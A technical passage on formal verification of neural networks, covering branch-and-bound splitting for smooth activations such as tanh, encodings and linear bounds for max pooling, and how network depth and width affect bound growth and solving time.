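For a ReLU on the same range, the triangle is 0.5 high at x = 0, so its relaxation starts out almost five times as loose as the one for tanh. But one split removes the ReLU's error, while the error for tanh never reaches zero. A ReLU with a range from 1 to 3 is stable and needs no relaxation, but tanh still has a gap of 0.092 on that range, and a tanh network has no stable neurons to drop from the problem. The error for tanh is tiny when a neuron's range is narrow, though, and falls below 0.001 for a range of width 0.1.

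### Queries with a margin and borderline queries

As with input splitting, finitely many splits are enough to verify a property whose smallest margin is positive, because the relaxation error eventually falls below that margin. If some input clearly violates the property, nearby inputs do too, so testing points in ever smaller boxes will eventually find a counterexample.

A verifier may never finish a query whose smallest margin is exactly zero. For example, a two-neuron network that computes 2·tanh(x) − tanh(2x) for x between 0 and 1 never has a negative output, and its output is 0 only at x = 0. To prove that the output is never negative on the leftmost piece, from 0 to w, the verifier needs a line below tanh(x) and a line above tanh(2x). The line above tanh(2x) must start at 0 or higher. If it starts above 0, the bound on the output is negative at x = 0. If it starts at 0, its slope must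 be at least 2, so it reaches at least 2w at x = w. The first term can contribute at most 2·tanh(w) there, and tanh(w) is smaller than w, so the bound is negative at x = w however small the piece is.

The verifier therefore cannot settle the claim on the leftmost piece, however often it halves that piece. If the claim is only that the output stays above −0.001, the verifier can prove it there by the time the piece is 1/16 wide.

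Neuron splitting in a ReLU network always ends, even at zero margin, but a proof that tight might not survive rounding anyway.

### What the complexity results say

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A short certificate of a violation only has to state which linear piece each neuron is on and which output condition fails, and a linear program can check the rest. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) describes any piecewise-linear network with a logical formula that uses only addition, comparison and fixed coefficients, and whose length is proportional to the network's size.

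This argument fails for smooth activations. Wurm (2024) points out in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* that the output may not be a rational number, or even the root of a polynomial with rational coefficients. It might then be impossible to determine which of two outputs is larger, even for a single known input.

Wurm (2023), in *Complexity of Reachability Problems*, shows that verification is complete for the complexity class based on the existential theory of the reals when the activation is any nonlinear polynomial, and at least that hard for the exponential function and various sigmoidal functions. The existential theory of the reals is the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This problem is at least as hard as any problem in NP and presumably much harder.

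For sigmoid and tanh, nobody knows whether any algorithm can answer every verification query. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac and Zohar, 2023) proves that this question is equivalent to an open problem posed by the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski asked whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that involves addition, multiplication and the exponential function.

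These results depend on borderline queries. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) study a version of the verification problem with a margin δ. The answer must be "yes" if some allowed input gives an output within δ of the undesired region, and "no" if every output is more than 2δ away from it. This version excludes queries in between. It is NP-complete for tanh, sigmoid, GELU and most other common smooth activations, even in networks six neurons wide.

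To show that the problem is in NP, the proof uses an input with a manageable number of digits as the certificate. The checker computes the output to within δ/4 and accepts if the result is within 1.5δ of the undesired region. The computed output is at most 1.25δ away in a "yes" case and more than 1.75δ away in a "no" case, so the margin prevents numerical error from changing the answer. To prove hardness, Bournez and colleagues approximate a ReLU network with a smooth one closely enough that the margin covers the difference. Their theorem does not cover softmax or attention.

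With a margin, verifying networks with smooth activations is in the same worst-case complexity class as verifying ReLU networks. This worst-case result is a poor guide to solving times on trained networks. A "yes" answer may also mean only that an output comes close to the undesired region.

### How GenBaB chooses its splits

Until 2023, the branch and bound in α,β-CROWN covered only ReLU networks, according to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023). *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GenBaB, which extends it to other functions. GenBaB keeps the search loop used for ReLUs, but it splits a neuron's range [l, u] at a point p inside it, creating two cases with ranges [l, p] and [p, u], instead of fixing the neuron on or off.

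A ReLU has only one sensible split point, 0, but a smooth activation has many. GenBaB scores a split point p by the total area left between the upper and lower lines on both sides of p. By this measure, 0.6 is a better split point than the midpoint even for tanh on [−1, 1]. With the tightest lines, splitting at 0.6 reduces the area from 0.218 to 0.151, while splitting at 0 reduces it to 0.163.

Searching for the best point at every split would be slow, so GenBaB searches in advance. For ranges between −5 and 5, it tries candidate points in steps of 0.01 and stores the best ones in a table. During verification, it looks up the closest stored range and splits in the middle if it finds no valid point. Building the table took 49 seconds for a sigmoid network and 82 seconds for a GELU network, and GenBaB reuses each table for every query on its network.

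To choose the neuron, GenBaB estimates how much each possible split would raise the final bound:

1. During the first bound propagation, it stores two linear functions of the network's input for each neuron, one below the neuron's value and one above it.
2. For a candidate split, it draws new lines around the activation that follows the neuron and updates the bound on the output as a linear function of that neuron's value.
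3. It replaces the neuron's value with the stored function of the input, skipping all the layers in between.
4. It minimises the result over the input box, which gives an estimate of the new bound for each of the two cases.

An older rule for ReLU networks stopped before the third step and discarded the remaining linear terms, so its estimates were rougher.

### Measured gains

Shi and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 to resist small perturbations and checked them against pixel changes of up to 1/255. The table shows how many of up to 100 images each method verified within 300 seconds. "Basic splitting" uses the older rule and always splits in the middle.

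| Activation and size (layers × neurons) | No splitting | Basic splitting | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4 × 100 | 28 | 34 | 58 |
| Sigmoid, 4 × 500 | 16 | 19 | 24 |
| Tanh, 4 × 100 | 25 | 34 | 49 |
| Tanh, 6 × 100 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Sine, 4 × 100 | 4 | 9 | 60 |
| Sine, 4 × 500 | 4 | 7 | 22 |
| GELU, 4 × 100 | 44 | 64 | 82 |
| GELU, 4 × 500 | 27 | 39 | 39 |

Most of the gain came from choosing better neurons to split. On the 4 × 100 networks, the new rule alone verified 57, 48, 56 and 74 images for sigmoid, tanh, sine and GELU, and the optimised split points added between one and eight more. Shi and colleagues had removed the images that plain CROWN could verify and those for which an attack found a counterexample, so the gain over a whole test set would be smaller in relative terms.

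Splitting helped less on digit classifiers from earlier studies. The next table shows how many of the first 100 test images each method verified. PRIMA is a verifier with multi-neuron relaxations, and VeriNet is an earlier branch-and-bound tool for sigmoid and tanh. The last column shows how many images withstood an attack, which is the most any correct verifier could prove.

| Network and largest pixel change | PRIMA | VeriNet | α,β-CROWN, no splitting | GenBaB | Withstood attack |
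|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 6 × 100, 0.015 | 53 | 65 | 62 | 71 | 93 |
| Sigmoid, 6 × 200, 0.012 | 73 | 81 | 81 | 83 | 99 |
| Sigmoid, 9 × 100, 0.015 | 56 | 56 | 62 | 62 | 92 |
| Tanh, 6 × 100, 0.006 | 61 | 31 | 65 | 65 | 94 |
| Tanh, 6 × 200, 0.002 | 68 | 30 | 72 | 78 | 97 |
| Tanh, 9 × 100, 0.006 | 52 | 16 | 58 | 59 | 96 |

Where splitting did not help, the initial bounds were too loose. Shi and colleagues think this may be because these networks were not trained for robustness. Even though the perturbations were small, between 16 and 37 images per network remained undecided.

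The choice of bounding lines also affects how many images are verified. DeepPoly and CROWN compute equivalent bounds on ReLU networks but use different lines for S-shaped curves. On the 9 × 100 tanh network, DeepPoly verified 18 images and plain CROWN verified 44, but on the 6 × 100 tanh network, DeepPoly verified 38 and plain CROWN verified 18.

On larger models with several kinds of nonlinearity, splitting smooth functions contributes little to GenBaB's main gains. For a small vision transformer with one layer and three attention heads, GenBaB raised the number of verified images from 1 to 49, out of 67 for which an attack had found no counterexample. Splitting only the ReLUs verified 47. The results were similar on a power grid benchmark, where a ReLU network predicts how to run the generators and further formulas check the physical constraints. GenBaB settled all 22 properties that had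 no known counterexample, compared with up to 21 when splitting only ReLUs and 16 without splitting.

Smooth activations also give verifiers more room for mistakes. One published result for Marabou lists 96 verified images on the 9 × 100 sigmoid network, but only 92 withstood attack, so at least four of those proofs must have been wrong.

### Which verifiers support which activations

Current tools vary in their support for smooth activations. α,β-CROWN handles sigmoid, tanh, GELU and trigonometric functions and can split any of them. PyRAT computes bounds for sigmoid and softmax, but its developers, as quoted by Kaulen and colleagues, call it complete only for ReLU-based networks. In the 2026 competition, nnenum was still a tool for ReLU networks, as was the newcomer Bright. Shmuel and Katz note that verifiers typically split cases only for piecewise-linear activations.

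*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* explains that input splitting also works with smooth activations when the network has few inputs, because the linear bounds on each activation curve tighten as the input boxes shrink. GenBaB instead splits individual neurons, and each split updates only that neuron's range.

The competition offers only indirect evidence on how well the tools handle smooth activations. In the overview by Ladner and colleagues, five main-track benchmarks, with 607 of the 3,373 instances, include sigmoid, softmax or trigonometric functions. α,β-CROWN left 209 instances unsettled across the whole track, so it must have settled at least 398 of these 607, or about two-thirds. However, most of these networks also contain ReLUs, and in the power-grid benchmark the smooth functions appear only in the formulas that check the prediction. None of the benchmark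 descriptions mentions tanh or GELU. The vision transformers are also simplified for verification, with only two or three layers and batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation.

The experiments by Shi and colleagues report no ordinary accuracies and include no ReLU networks matched to the smooth ones, so a designer can't use them to compare the accuracy and verification times of ReLU and tanh networks trained in the same way. The case for ReLU therefore rests on its exact encoding, its stable neurons and its wider support among verifiers.

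If a task needs bounded outputs but not a smooth curve, the network can use hard tanh, which solvers can encode exactly. Hard tanh differs from tanh by up to 0.24, so it is better to train the network with it from the start than to swap it in afterwards.

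## Max pooling, average pooling and strided convolution

Image networks usually shrink their feature maps, the grids of outputs that each filter produces, as they get deeper. A pooling layer replaces each small window of a map, typically 2 × 2, with one number. Max pooling keeps the largest of the four values, and average pooling takes their mean. A strided convolution shrinks the map without a pooling layer by applying its filter only at every second position in each direction. All three can reduce a 24 × 24 map to 12 × 12, but only max pooling adds binary variables to an exact encoding.

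Average pooling of four values is the linear equation y = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/4. A convolution is also linear, and *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2018) writes it as a linear constraint. A stride only reduces the number of positions where the convolution is applied. Neither operation therefore adds relaxation error. A modeller can also merge average pooling into the next layer. For example, 2 × 2 average pooling followed by a 3 × 3 convolution computes the same function as one 6 × 6 convolution with a stride of 2.

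Linear layers still pass on errors from earlier layers. If the relaxation overestimates four inputs by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, it overestimates their average by 0.35. The error passed on to their maximum can be as large as 0.8, and relaxing the maximum itself can add more.

### Three exact encodings of a maximum

Let y be the largest of x₁ to xₖ, where each xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. The inequalities y ≥ xᵢ always hold. As with the ReLU, what is missing is a ceiling on y, and the ceiling depends on which input is largest. The usual encoding has one binary variable per input. Bunel and colleagues write it as follows, with U as the largest of the upper bounds:

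- y ≥ xᵢ for every i
- y ≤ xᵢ + (U − lᵢ)(1 − aᵢ) for every i
- a₁ + … + aₖ = 1
- aᵢ ∈ {0, 1} for every i

If aᵢ = 1, the second line becomes y ≤ xᵢ, so y = xᵢ, and the first line then requires every other input to be at most xᵢ. For inputs whose variable is 0, the second line's upper bound on y is at least U, so it does not restrict y. A modeller can tighten the constant for input i by using the largest upper bound among the other inputs, because y equals one of those inputs when aᵢ = 0.

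Kouvaros and Lomuscio number the inputs in binary instead, so that k inputs need only log₂ k binary variables, rounded up. With four inputs, two variables d₁ and d₂ and a large enough constant M, the ceilings are:

- y ≤ x₁ + M(d₁ + d₂)
- y ≤ x₂ + M(1 − d₁ + d₂)
- y ≤ x₃ + M(d₁ + 1 − d₂)
- y ≤ x₄ + M(2 − d₁ − d₂)

Each of the four combinations of d₁ and d₂ removes the extra term from exactly one line. If k is not a power of 2, some combinations match no input, and the encoding needs an inequality to exclude each of them. A 3 × 3 window has nine inputs and four binary variables, so the encoding must exclude seven of the 16 combinations.

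The third encoding turns the maximum into ReLUs, using

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂)

For four inputs, the network compares two pairs and then the larger value from each, and k inputs need k − 1 comparisons. Bunel and colleagues used this conversion for the verifier Reluplex, which did not support max pooling. The second ReLU in their formula for each pair is always active, so each comparison needs only one binary variable. As with maxout, the constants should come from bounds on the difference x₁ − x₂. This difference often varies less than the separate ranges of x₁ and x₂ would allow, because neighbouring outputs of a convolution share many inputs.

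Using fewer binary variables does not make the relaxation tighter. Suppose that all four inputs range from 0 to 1 and M = 1. When every input is 0, the true maximum is 0, but the LP relaxations allow more:

| Encoding | Binary variables for k inputs | For four inputs | Largest output allowed when all inputs are 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable per input | k | 4 | 0.75 |
| Logarithmic | log₂ k, rounded up | 2 | 1 |
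| Pairwise, in two rounds | k − 1 | 3 | 1 |

Comparing the inputs one after another instead of in two rounds lowers the last figure to 0.875. With the logarithmic encoding, the solver also still has to distinguish four cases, one for each input that could be the maximum, so halving the number of variables does not necessarily halve the search.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio tested their logarithmic encoding on a digit classifier with one convolutional layer of three 15 × 15 filters and 2 × 2 pooling. The layer has 147 pooling windows, for which the encoding needs 294 binary variables instead of 588. They checked whether the predicted digit stayed the same when the image was shifted, rescaled, or changed in brightness or contrast. With a limit of 200 seconds, Gurobi settled at least 87 of 100 images in 18 of 20 settings. But at most seven images per setting were found to be robust, so the times mostly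 show how quickly Gurobi found counterexamples. They tested no other pooling encoding, so the results don't show whether the logarithmic one is faster.

### Counting windows and removing inputs

A 24 × 24 map with 16 channels holds 9,216 values. Non-overlapping 2 × 2 windows divide it into 12 × 12 × 16 = 2,304 groups of four. Overlapping 3 × 3 windows with a stride of 2 also give 2,304 outputs if the layer pads the edges, but each output has nine inputs.

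| Encoding | Binary variables, 2 × 2 windows | Binary variables, 3 × 3 windows |
|---|---|---|
| One variable per input | 9,216 | 20,736 |
| Logarithmic | 4,608 | 9,216 |
| Pairwise | 6,912 | 18,432 |

These counts are upper limits, because bounds can rule out many inputs before the search. If some input is always at least 0.5, an input that never exceeds 0.4 cannot be the largest. In general, a verifier can remove every input whose upper bound is below the largest lower bound in the window.

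Suppose the four ranges are 0.2 to 0.6, 0.5 to 0.9, 0.1 to 0.4 and 0.3 to 0.7. The largest lower bound is 0.5, so the third input, which is at most 0.4, cannot be the maximum and can be removed. The remaining three inputs need three binary variables in the encoding that uses one per input, and two in either of the other encodings. If only one input remains, the maximum equals that input and the window needs no binary variables. Bounds on differences can remove more inputs. If x₁ − x₂ is never negative, x₂ can be removed even though the two ranges overlap.

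Smaller input regions therefore help, as they do with ReLU stability. In a small box around an image, max pooling is linear over a window with one clearly dominant value, but in a window over a flat patch, all four values may remain candidates for the maximum.

### Pooling before the ReLU

Convolutional networks commonly apply the ReLU first and then take the maximum. The order makes no difference to the output, because both versions compute the largest of 0, x₁, …, xₖ:

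max(ReLU(x₁), …, ReLU(xₖ)) = ReLU(max(x₁, …, xₖ))

Pooling first leaves one ReLU per window instead of one per input. In the worked example, this reduces the layer's ReLUs from 9,216 to 2,304. The swap requires no retraining, and it is exact even in floating-point arithmetic because max pooling and ReLU select values without rounding them. It also works for any other activation that never decreases, including sigmoid, tanh and leaky ReLU with a positive slope. It fails for the absolute value and GELU, which both decrease for some negative inputs.

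The swap never increases the number of unstable ReLUs. The remaining ReLU is unstable only if every input to the window can be negative and at least one can also be positive, in which case the original ReLU on that input was unstable too.

However, the verifier should treat 0 as one more candidate for the maximum. For example, if the ranges before the ReLU are −3 to −1, −4 to 2, −2 to 1 and −5 to −2, the largest lower bound without 0 is −2, so only the last input can be discarded. The pairwise encoding then needs two comparisons and a ReLU. With 0 included, the first input can also be discarded because it is never positive. The remaining two inputs and 0 need only two comparisons.

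### Upper bounds on a maximum

A maximum bends wherever two inputs tie for largest, rather than only at zero like a ReLU, so a tight relaxation needs several planes in several dimensions. Converting the maximum to ReLUs doesn't avoid the problem, because single-neuron triangle bounds cannot be exact for the maximum of two inputs in any ReLU network, as an earlier section noted.

For max pooling, the inequalities y ≥ xᵢ together give the tightest possible lower bound on the output y, and an LP can use all of them. Linear bound propagation has to use just one for each window. If it uses y ≥ x₁, the bound is loose whenever another input is larger than x₁.

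The methods differ mainly in their upper bounds:

- Planet, an early complete verifier, adds up how far each input exceeds its lower bound and adds the largest lower bound.
- DeepPoly uses the largest upper bound as a constant.
- CNN-Abs, from Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*, gives an LP three planes at once.
- Ti-Lin, from Xiao, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation*, uses the one plane that leaves the smallest volume above the function.
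- MaxLin, from Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, uses a plane whose highest value is as low as possible.
- CAPM, from Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *CAPM*, compares the inputs one after another and relaxes each comparison as a ReLU.

For example, take four inputs that start at 0 and reach at most 4, 3, 2 and 1. The formulas give the following bounds, with CAPM's comparisons in that order:

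| Method | Upper bound on the maximum | All inputs lowest (true value 0) | All at midpoint (true value 2) | All highest (true value 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| DeepPoly | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| CNN-Abs | Smallest of x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄, 1 + 0.75x₁ + 0.67x₂ + 0.5x₃, and 3 + 0.25x₁ | 0 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Ti-Lin | 2 + 0.5x₁ + 0.33x₂ | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| MaxLin | 3 + 0.25x₁ | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
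| CAPM | 2.78 + 0.30x₁ + 0.23x₂ + 0.27x₃ + 0.20x₄ | 2.78 | 4.10 | 5.42 |

The inputs (4, 0, 2, 1) and (0, 3, 0, 0) have maxima 4 and 3, so any convex relaxation of max pooling that covers both must allow an output as high as 3.5 at their midpoint.

MaxLin's plane is the third of the three planes in CNN-Abs, so an LP that uses all three is at least as tight as one that uses MaxLin's plane alone. Bound propagation, however, can use only one plane at a time. In a small example network from Ostrovsky and colleagues, interval arithmetic bounds the output by 7, and so does an LP that combines the pooling bounds of Planet, DeepPoly and another verifier, CNN-Cert. With the CNN-Abs planes, the LP lowers the bound to 6.5.

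When it is uncertain which input is largest, the Ti-Lin and MaxLin planes both pass through the average of the two largest upper bounds at the centre of the input box. A plane's average height over a box equals its height at the centre, so the two methods are equally tight by volume. Unlike MaxLin's plane, Ti-Lin's can rise above the largest value that any input can take.

Xiao and colleagues attribute MaxLin's advantage to the volume left around the ReLU and the pooling layer together. The formulas don't support this explanation. The upper edge of a ReLU's triangle maps the middle of the input range to the middle of the output range, so Ti-Lin and MaxLin tie there too. The volumes Xiao and colleagues sampled do favour MaxLin, and the formulas don't explain why. MaxLin's lower peak seems a more likely reason for any advantage.

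### How much the bounds help

Ti-Lin and MaxLin are incomplete methods. To compare them, Xiao and colleagues searched for the largest pixel change that each could prove harmless, averaged over ten images per network. All the networks below use ReLUs and max pooling, and Tiny ImageNet is a set of larger colour photographs with 200 classes:

| Network | CNN-Cert | Ti-Lin | MaxLin |
|---|---|---|---|
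| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.0132 | 0.0184 | 0.0208 |
| MNIST, 5 layers | 0.0129 | 0.0182 | 0.0271 |
| MNIST, 8 layers | 0.0085 | 0.0122 | 0.0167 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 0.00108 | 0.00129 | 0.00147 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers | 0.00056 | 0.00070 | 0.00085 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 7 layers | 0.00077 | 0.00123 | 0.00128 |

The methods took about the same time, because only the pooling bounds differed. Ti-Lin and MaxLin both clearly improve on CNN-Cert, but it is unclear from the published results which of the two is better. The earlier Ti-Lin paper reports 0.0019 for Ti-Lin on the four-layer CIFAR-10 network, well above both methods' figures in the table, although its CNN-Cert figure is the same as the table's. The Ti-Lin results in that paper are also better than MaxLin's on all five CIFAR-10 networks that both papers cover.

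The CIFAR-10 figures are also very small in practice. Neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image differ by 1/255, or about 0.0039. MaxLin's proofs for CIFAR-10 cover changes of less than half a level, so the box around an 8-bit image contains no other 8-bit image.

On 100 inputs to one CIFAR-10 network, MaxLin's share of certified inputs was also up to 9.1% higher than those of α,β-CROWN, which uses branch and bound, and MN-BaB, which combines branch and bound with multi-neuron relaxations. MaxLin ran up to 96.5 times as fast as α,β-CROWN and up to 14.1 times as fast as MN-BaB. When MaxLin also used multi-neuron relaxations for the ReLUs, its lead in certified inputs rose to as much as 15.2%, and its running time was similar to MN-BaB's.

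An incomplete method can beat a complete one only when the complete one stops early or lacks full support for a layer. The result therefore reflects the max pooling implementations of the time more than branch and bound itself. It also covers only one network, with pixel changes of at most 0.0011.

CAPM's results also need careful reading. On a small digit network trained against attacks, with a perturbation of 0.04, CAPM verified 84% of images in 1.95 seconds each. PRIMA, the multi-neuron verifier, verified 85% in 149.7 seconds each, and DeepPoly verified 53% in 8.19 seconds each. On the largest digit network, CAPM verified 73% of images while PRIMA and DeepPoly each verified 86%, but CAPM was more than four times as fast as either.

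Bai and colleagues also report that CAPM verified 94% of images on another digit network, while α,β-CROWN verified only 33%. But they counted an image as unverified whenever α,β-CROWN started to branch on it, because branching on max-pooling networks took more than 13 gigabytes of graphics memory or more than five minutes per image. Their comparison therefore covers only the initial bounds of the two methods and leaves out the branching that makes α,β-CROWN complete.

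Max pooling over many inputs seems especially hard to verify. PointNet, which classifies a three-dimensional shape from a set of points, takes maxima over all the points. With a perturbation of 0.005, MaxLin certified 74% of shapes for a network with 16 points, 48% with 64 points and 4% with 256 points. The window size may account for only part of the drop, because the networks differ in other ways and more points give an attacker more to change. An exact encoding of a maximum over 256 values needs 256 binary variables with one per input, 255 with pairwise comparisons and eight with the logarithmic encoding.

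### Complete verification with max pooling

A complete verifier can treat max pooling as a choice among cases. Planet creates one case for each input that could be the largest in a window, so a 2 × 2 window produces up to four cases. Marabou verifies any piecewise-linear network, including those with max pooling. A MILP solver needs only one of the encodings above.

A MILP encoding of max pooling is enough for small networks. Bunel and colleagues tested one on 500 queries about collision-detection networks with a max-pooling layer between two small hidden layers. It solved all of them correctly when it minimised the output margin. Versions that only searched for a violation sometimes returned false counterexamples because of the large constants in the encoding.

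CNN-Abs uses pooling layers to make the network smaller. It works as follows:

1. Compute bounds for a convolutional or pooling layer deep in the network.
2. Cut the connections into that layer and treat its neurons as free inputs within those bounds. Delete all earlier neurons that no longer affect the output.
3. Give the smaller network to a complete verifier. A proof for it is also a proof for the original, because the free inputs include every combination that the original can produce.
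4. If the verifier finds a counterexample, run the original network on it. If it is false, restore some of the connections and repeat.

CNN-Abs is complete if the underlying verifier is, since in the worst case it ends with the original network. Ostrovsky and colleagues tested it with Marabou as the underlying verifier on 900 robustness queries for three digit classifiers, with a one-hour limit per query. CNN-Abs settled 573 queries, and Marabou alone settled 506. Of the 526 proofs CNN-Abs found, 496 needed no restored connections, which suggests that much of the detail before the pooling layer was unnecessary for them. However, 33 of the 47 counterexamples required the whole network. The experiment does not separate the effect of the new pooling bounds from that of deleting neurons.

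Even with this help, the networks were small, with 2,719 to 4,636 neurons. For pixel changes of up to 0.03, CNN-Abs settled 87 of 100 queries on the first network, 22 on the second and five on the third. All three networks apply their ReLUs before pooling. In the first, the swap described above would reduce the number of ReLUs in the convolutional blocks from 820 to 205.

The comparisons with α,β-CROWN date from 2024 and don't reliably show how its current version performs. Its memory problem came from the implementation, and Xiao and colleagues note that α,β-CROWN can also use MaxLin's bounds. A designer who plans to use max pooling should test the chosen verifier on a small example first, because a verifier may support bounds for the layer even if branching on it is impractical.

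### Replacing max pooling

The best-known test of replacing max pooling is *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) by Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, who compared related networks on CIFAR-10. Without extra training images made by altering the originals, their third base network had these error rates:

| Design | Test error |
|---|---|
| Max pooling | 9.74% |
| No pooling, with a stride in the preceding convolution | 10.19% |
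| Each pooling layer replaced by a new strided convolution | 9.08% |
| Max pooling, plus an extra convolution before each pooling layer | 9.31% |

The last row is the fairest comparison for the third because the two have about the same number of parameters. They differ by only 0.23 points, so strided convolution can match max pooling on this task. Simply dropping the pooling layers made the result 0.45 points worse. The comparison did not include average pooling in place of max pooling.

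For verification, the replacement that kept accuracy has a drawback: a ReLU follows each new convolution and brings binary variables back. The counts below continue the worked example, assuming 2 × 2 windows, 16 channels throughout and no stable neurons:

| Design | ReLU variables | Pooling variables | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, ReLU, max pooling (pairwise) | 9,216 | 6,912 | 16,128 |
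| Convolution, max pooling (pairwise), ReLU | 2,304 | 6,912 | 9,216 |
| Convolution, max pooling (logarithmic), ReLU | 2,304 | 4,608 | 6,912 |
| Convolution, ReLU, average pooling | 9,216 | 0 | 9,216 |
| Convolution, ReLU, new strided convolution, ReLU | 11,520 | 0 | 11,520 |
| Strided convolution, ReLU | 2,304 | 0 | 2,304 |

An added strided convolution therefore needs more binary variables than max pooling with the ReLU moved after it. The large saving comes from giving an existing convolution a stride, which also removes three-quarters of its ReLUs. Average pooling saves nothing over reordered max pooling with pairwise comparisons, because moving the ReLU after average pooling changes the result. For the inputs −1 and 1, applying the ReLU first gives an average of 0.5, while averaging first gives 0. A designer could train a different network that averages before the ReLU, which would need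 only 2,304 variables but might be less accurate.

Choosing average pooling over max pooling could increase or decrease robustness. If an attacker changes one input to a 2 × 2 window by 0.4, the average moves by 0.1, while the maximum can move by the full 0.4. But changes to inputs that stay below the largest don't affect the maximum. If every input can change by up to ε, neither layer's output can change by more than ε, so the pooling layer alone gives no reason to prefer either type. Any difference in robustness then depends on how training adapts the rest of the network. The verification experiments above don't show which type is more robust, because they compare different verifiers on the same max-pooling networks instead of matched networks with different pooling.

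## Depth and width at a given number of neurons

A network with 500 ReLUs can have ten layers of 50, two layers of 250 or anything in between. The big-M encoding needs at most 500 binary variables in every case. But the arrangement affects how fast the bounds widen, how many inputs each neuron has and how many linear pieces the network can have, so solving times can differ greatly.

### How bounds grow with depth

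Take a network with 50 inputs between −1 and 1 and 50 neurons in every layer. Each neuron has 25 weights of 0.1, 25 weights of −0.1 and no bias. In the first layer, interval arithmetic gives bounds of ±50 × 0.1 = ±5. The ReLU turns this range into 0 to 5. A neuron in the second layer is highest when its 25 positive weights meet inputs of 5 and its 25 negative weights meet inputs of 0, which gives 25 × 0.1 × 5 = 12.5. The lower bound is −12.5 by symmetry. Every further layer multiplies the bounds by 2.5 again:

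| Layer | Interval bounds | Largest relaxation error of one neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | ±12.5 | 6.25 |
| 3 | ±31.3 | 15.6 |
| 5 | ±195 | 98 |
| 10 | ±19,073 | 9,537 |

With bounds this loose, no neuron is provably stable, and the relaxation in the last layers is almost useless. Constants this large can also cause the numerical errors mentioned earlier.

The true ranges are usually much smaller, because the neurons in a layer share their inputs and can't all reach their extremes at once. A first-layer neuron outputs 5 only if every input with a positive weight is at its maximum and every input with a negative weight is at its minimum. Those same input values leave a second neuron's pre-activation close to 0 if its weights match the signs of the first neuron's in about half the positions. Interval arithmetic still includes the case where both neurons output 5 at once.

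A rough calculation shows how large the gap can be. The 50 inputs form a vector of length at most √50, or about 7.1. If the signs of the weights are random, each layer can lengthen a vector by a factor of at most about 1.4, and a ReLU never lengthens one. After nine layers the length is at most about 160, so a neuron in the tenth layer, whose weight vector has length 0.71, stays within about ±113. The interval bounds are almost 170 times as wide as this range. They are exact only in unusual cases, such as when all the neurons in a layer are copies of one neuron or its negative.

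Bounding methods give different results even in small networks. In *ReLU networks as surrogate models in mixed-integer linear programs*, Grimstad and Andersson (2019) generated ten untrained networks with three inputs and hidden layers of 20, 20 and 10 neurons. The average distance between a neuron's lower and upper bound was 3.66 with interval arithmetic, 1.94 with linear programs and 1.26 with exact mixed-integer programs.

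### What width changes

A wider layer has more neurons that may need a binary variable, and it gives every neuron in the next layer more inputs. More inputs widen the bounds too, so width also contributes to their growth. Suppose that a neuron with n inputs has weights of size 1/√n, half of them positive. The bounds then grow by a factor of √n/2 per layer, which is larger for wide layers. Narrow networks have more layers over which to compound the growth, however, and this matters far more:

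| Arrangement of 500 neurons | Growth per layer | Last-layer bounds relative to the first layer's | Weights between hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 layers of 50 | 3.5 | 86,000 | 22,500 |
| 5 layers of 100 | 5 | 625 | 40,000 |
| 2 layers of 250 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 62,500 |

The last column shows that two networks with the same number of neurons can differ almost threefold in their number of weights. The wide arrangement has more weights, so its linear programs contain more coefficients, and the extended formulation, the tightest encoding of a single neuron, needs about one extra variable per weight. The two networks may also differ in what they can learn.

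### Linear regions

A ReLU network's linear regions are the pieces of its input domain on which it is linear. Each region corresponds to an on/off pattern of the neurons that some input produces, so the number of regions is the number of cases a search would have to check if it never ruled out several at once.

Depth raises the possible number of regions much faster than width does. For L layers of W neurons and n₀ inputs, Grimstad and Andersson cite an upper bound proportional to W^(L·n₀). With two inputs and 500 neurons, this expression is 250,000 for a single layer, about 4 × 10⁹ for two layers of 250 and about 10³⁴ for ten layers of 50. Each neuron in a single layer adds one straight line across the two-dimensional domain, and 500 lines can divide it into at most 125,251 regions. In deeper layers, the lines can bend where they cross an earlier neuron's line, so one neuron can add many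 more regions.

These are upper limits, and trained networks may have far fewer regions. The number of regions is also a poor predictor of solving time, because a good bound can rule out a huge number of regions at once. Plate and colleagues, whose 1,080 small networks appeared in the comparison of clipped activations, counted the regions exactly by moving from each region to its neighbours. Their weakest L1 penalty left the number of regions at 0.996 of the original, but it cut the distance between bounds to 0.261 and solving time to 0.280 of their original values, and raised the share of stable neurons by 21 percentage points. In that comparison, the bounds and stable neurons must have affected solving time more than the number of regions did.

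### Tightening and rescaling

Interval bounds also grow exponentially in trained networks, as Plate and colleagues showed in a plot for a network with ten hidden layers. Tightening the bounds with linear programs lowered the constants in the last layer by roughly two orders of magnitude, but they still grew exponentially. Over all 1,080 networks, tightening cut solving time to 0.57 of the original, but the solver finished only one more problem within 300 seconds, 912 instead of 911.

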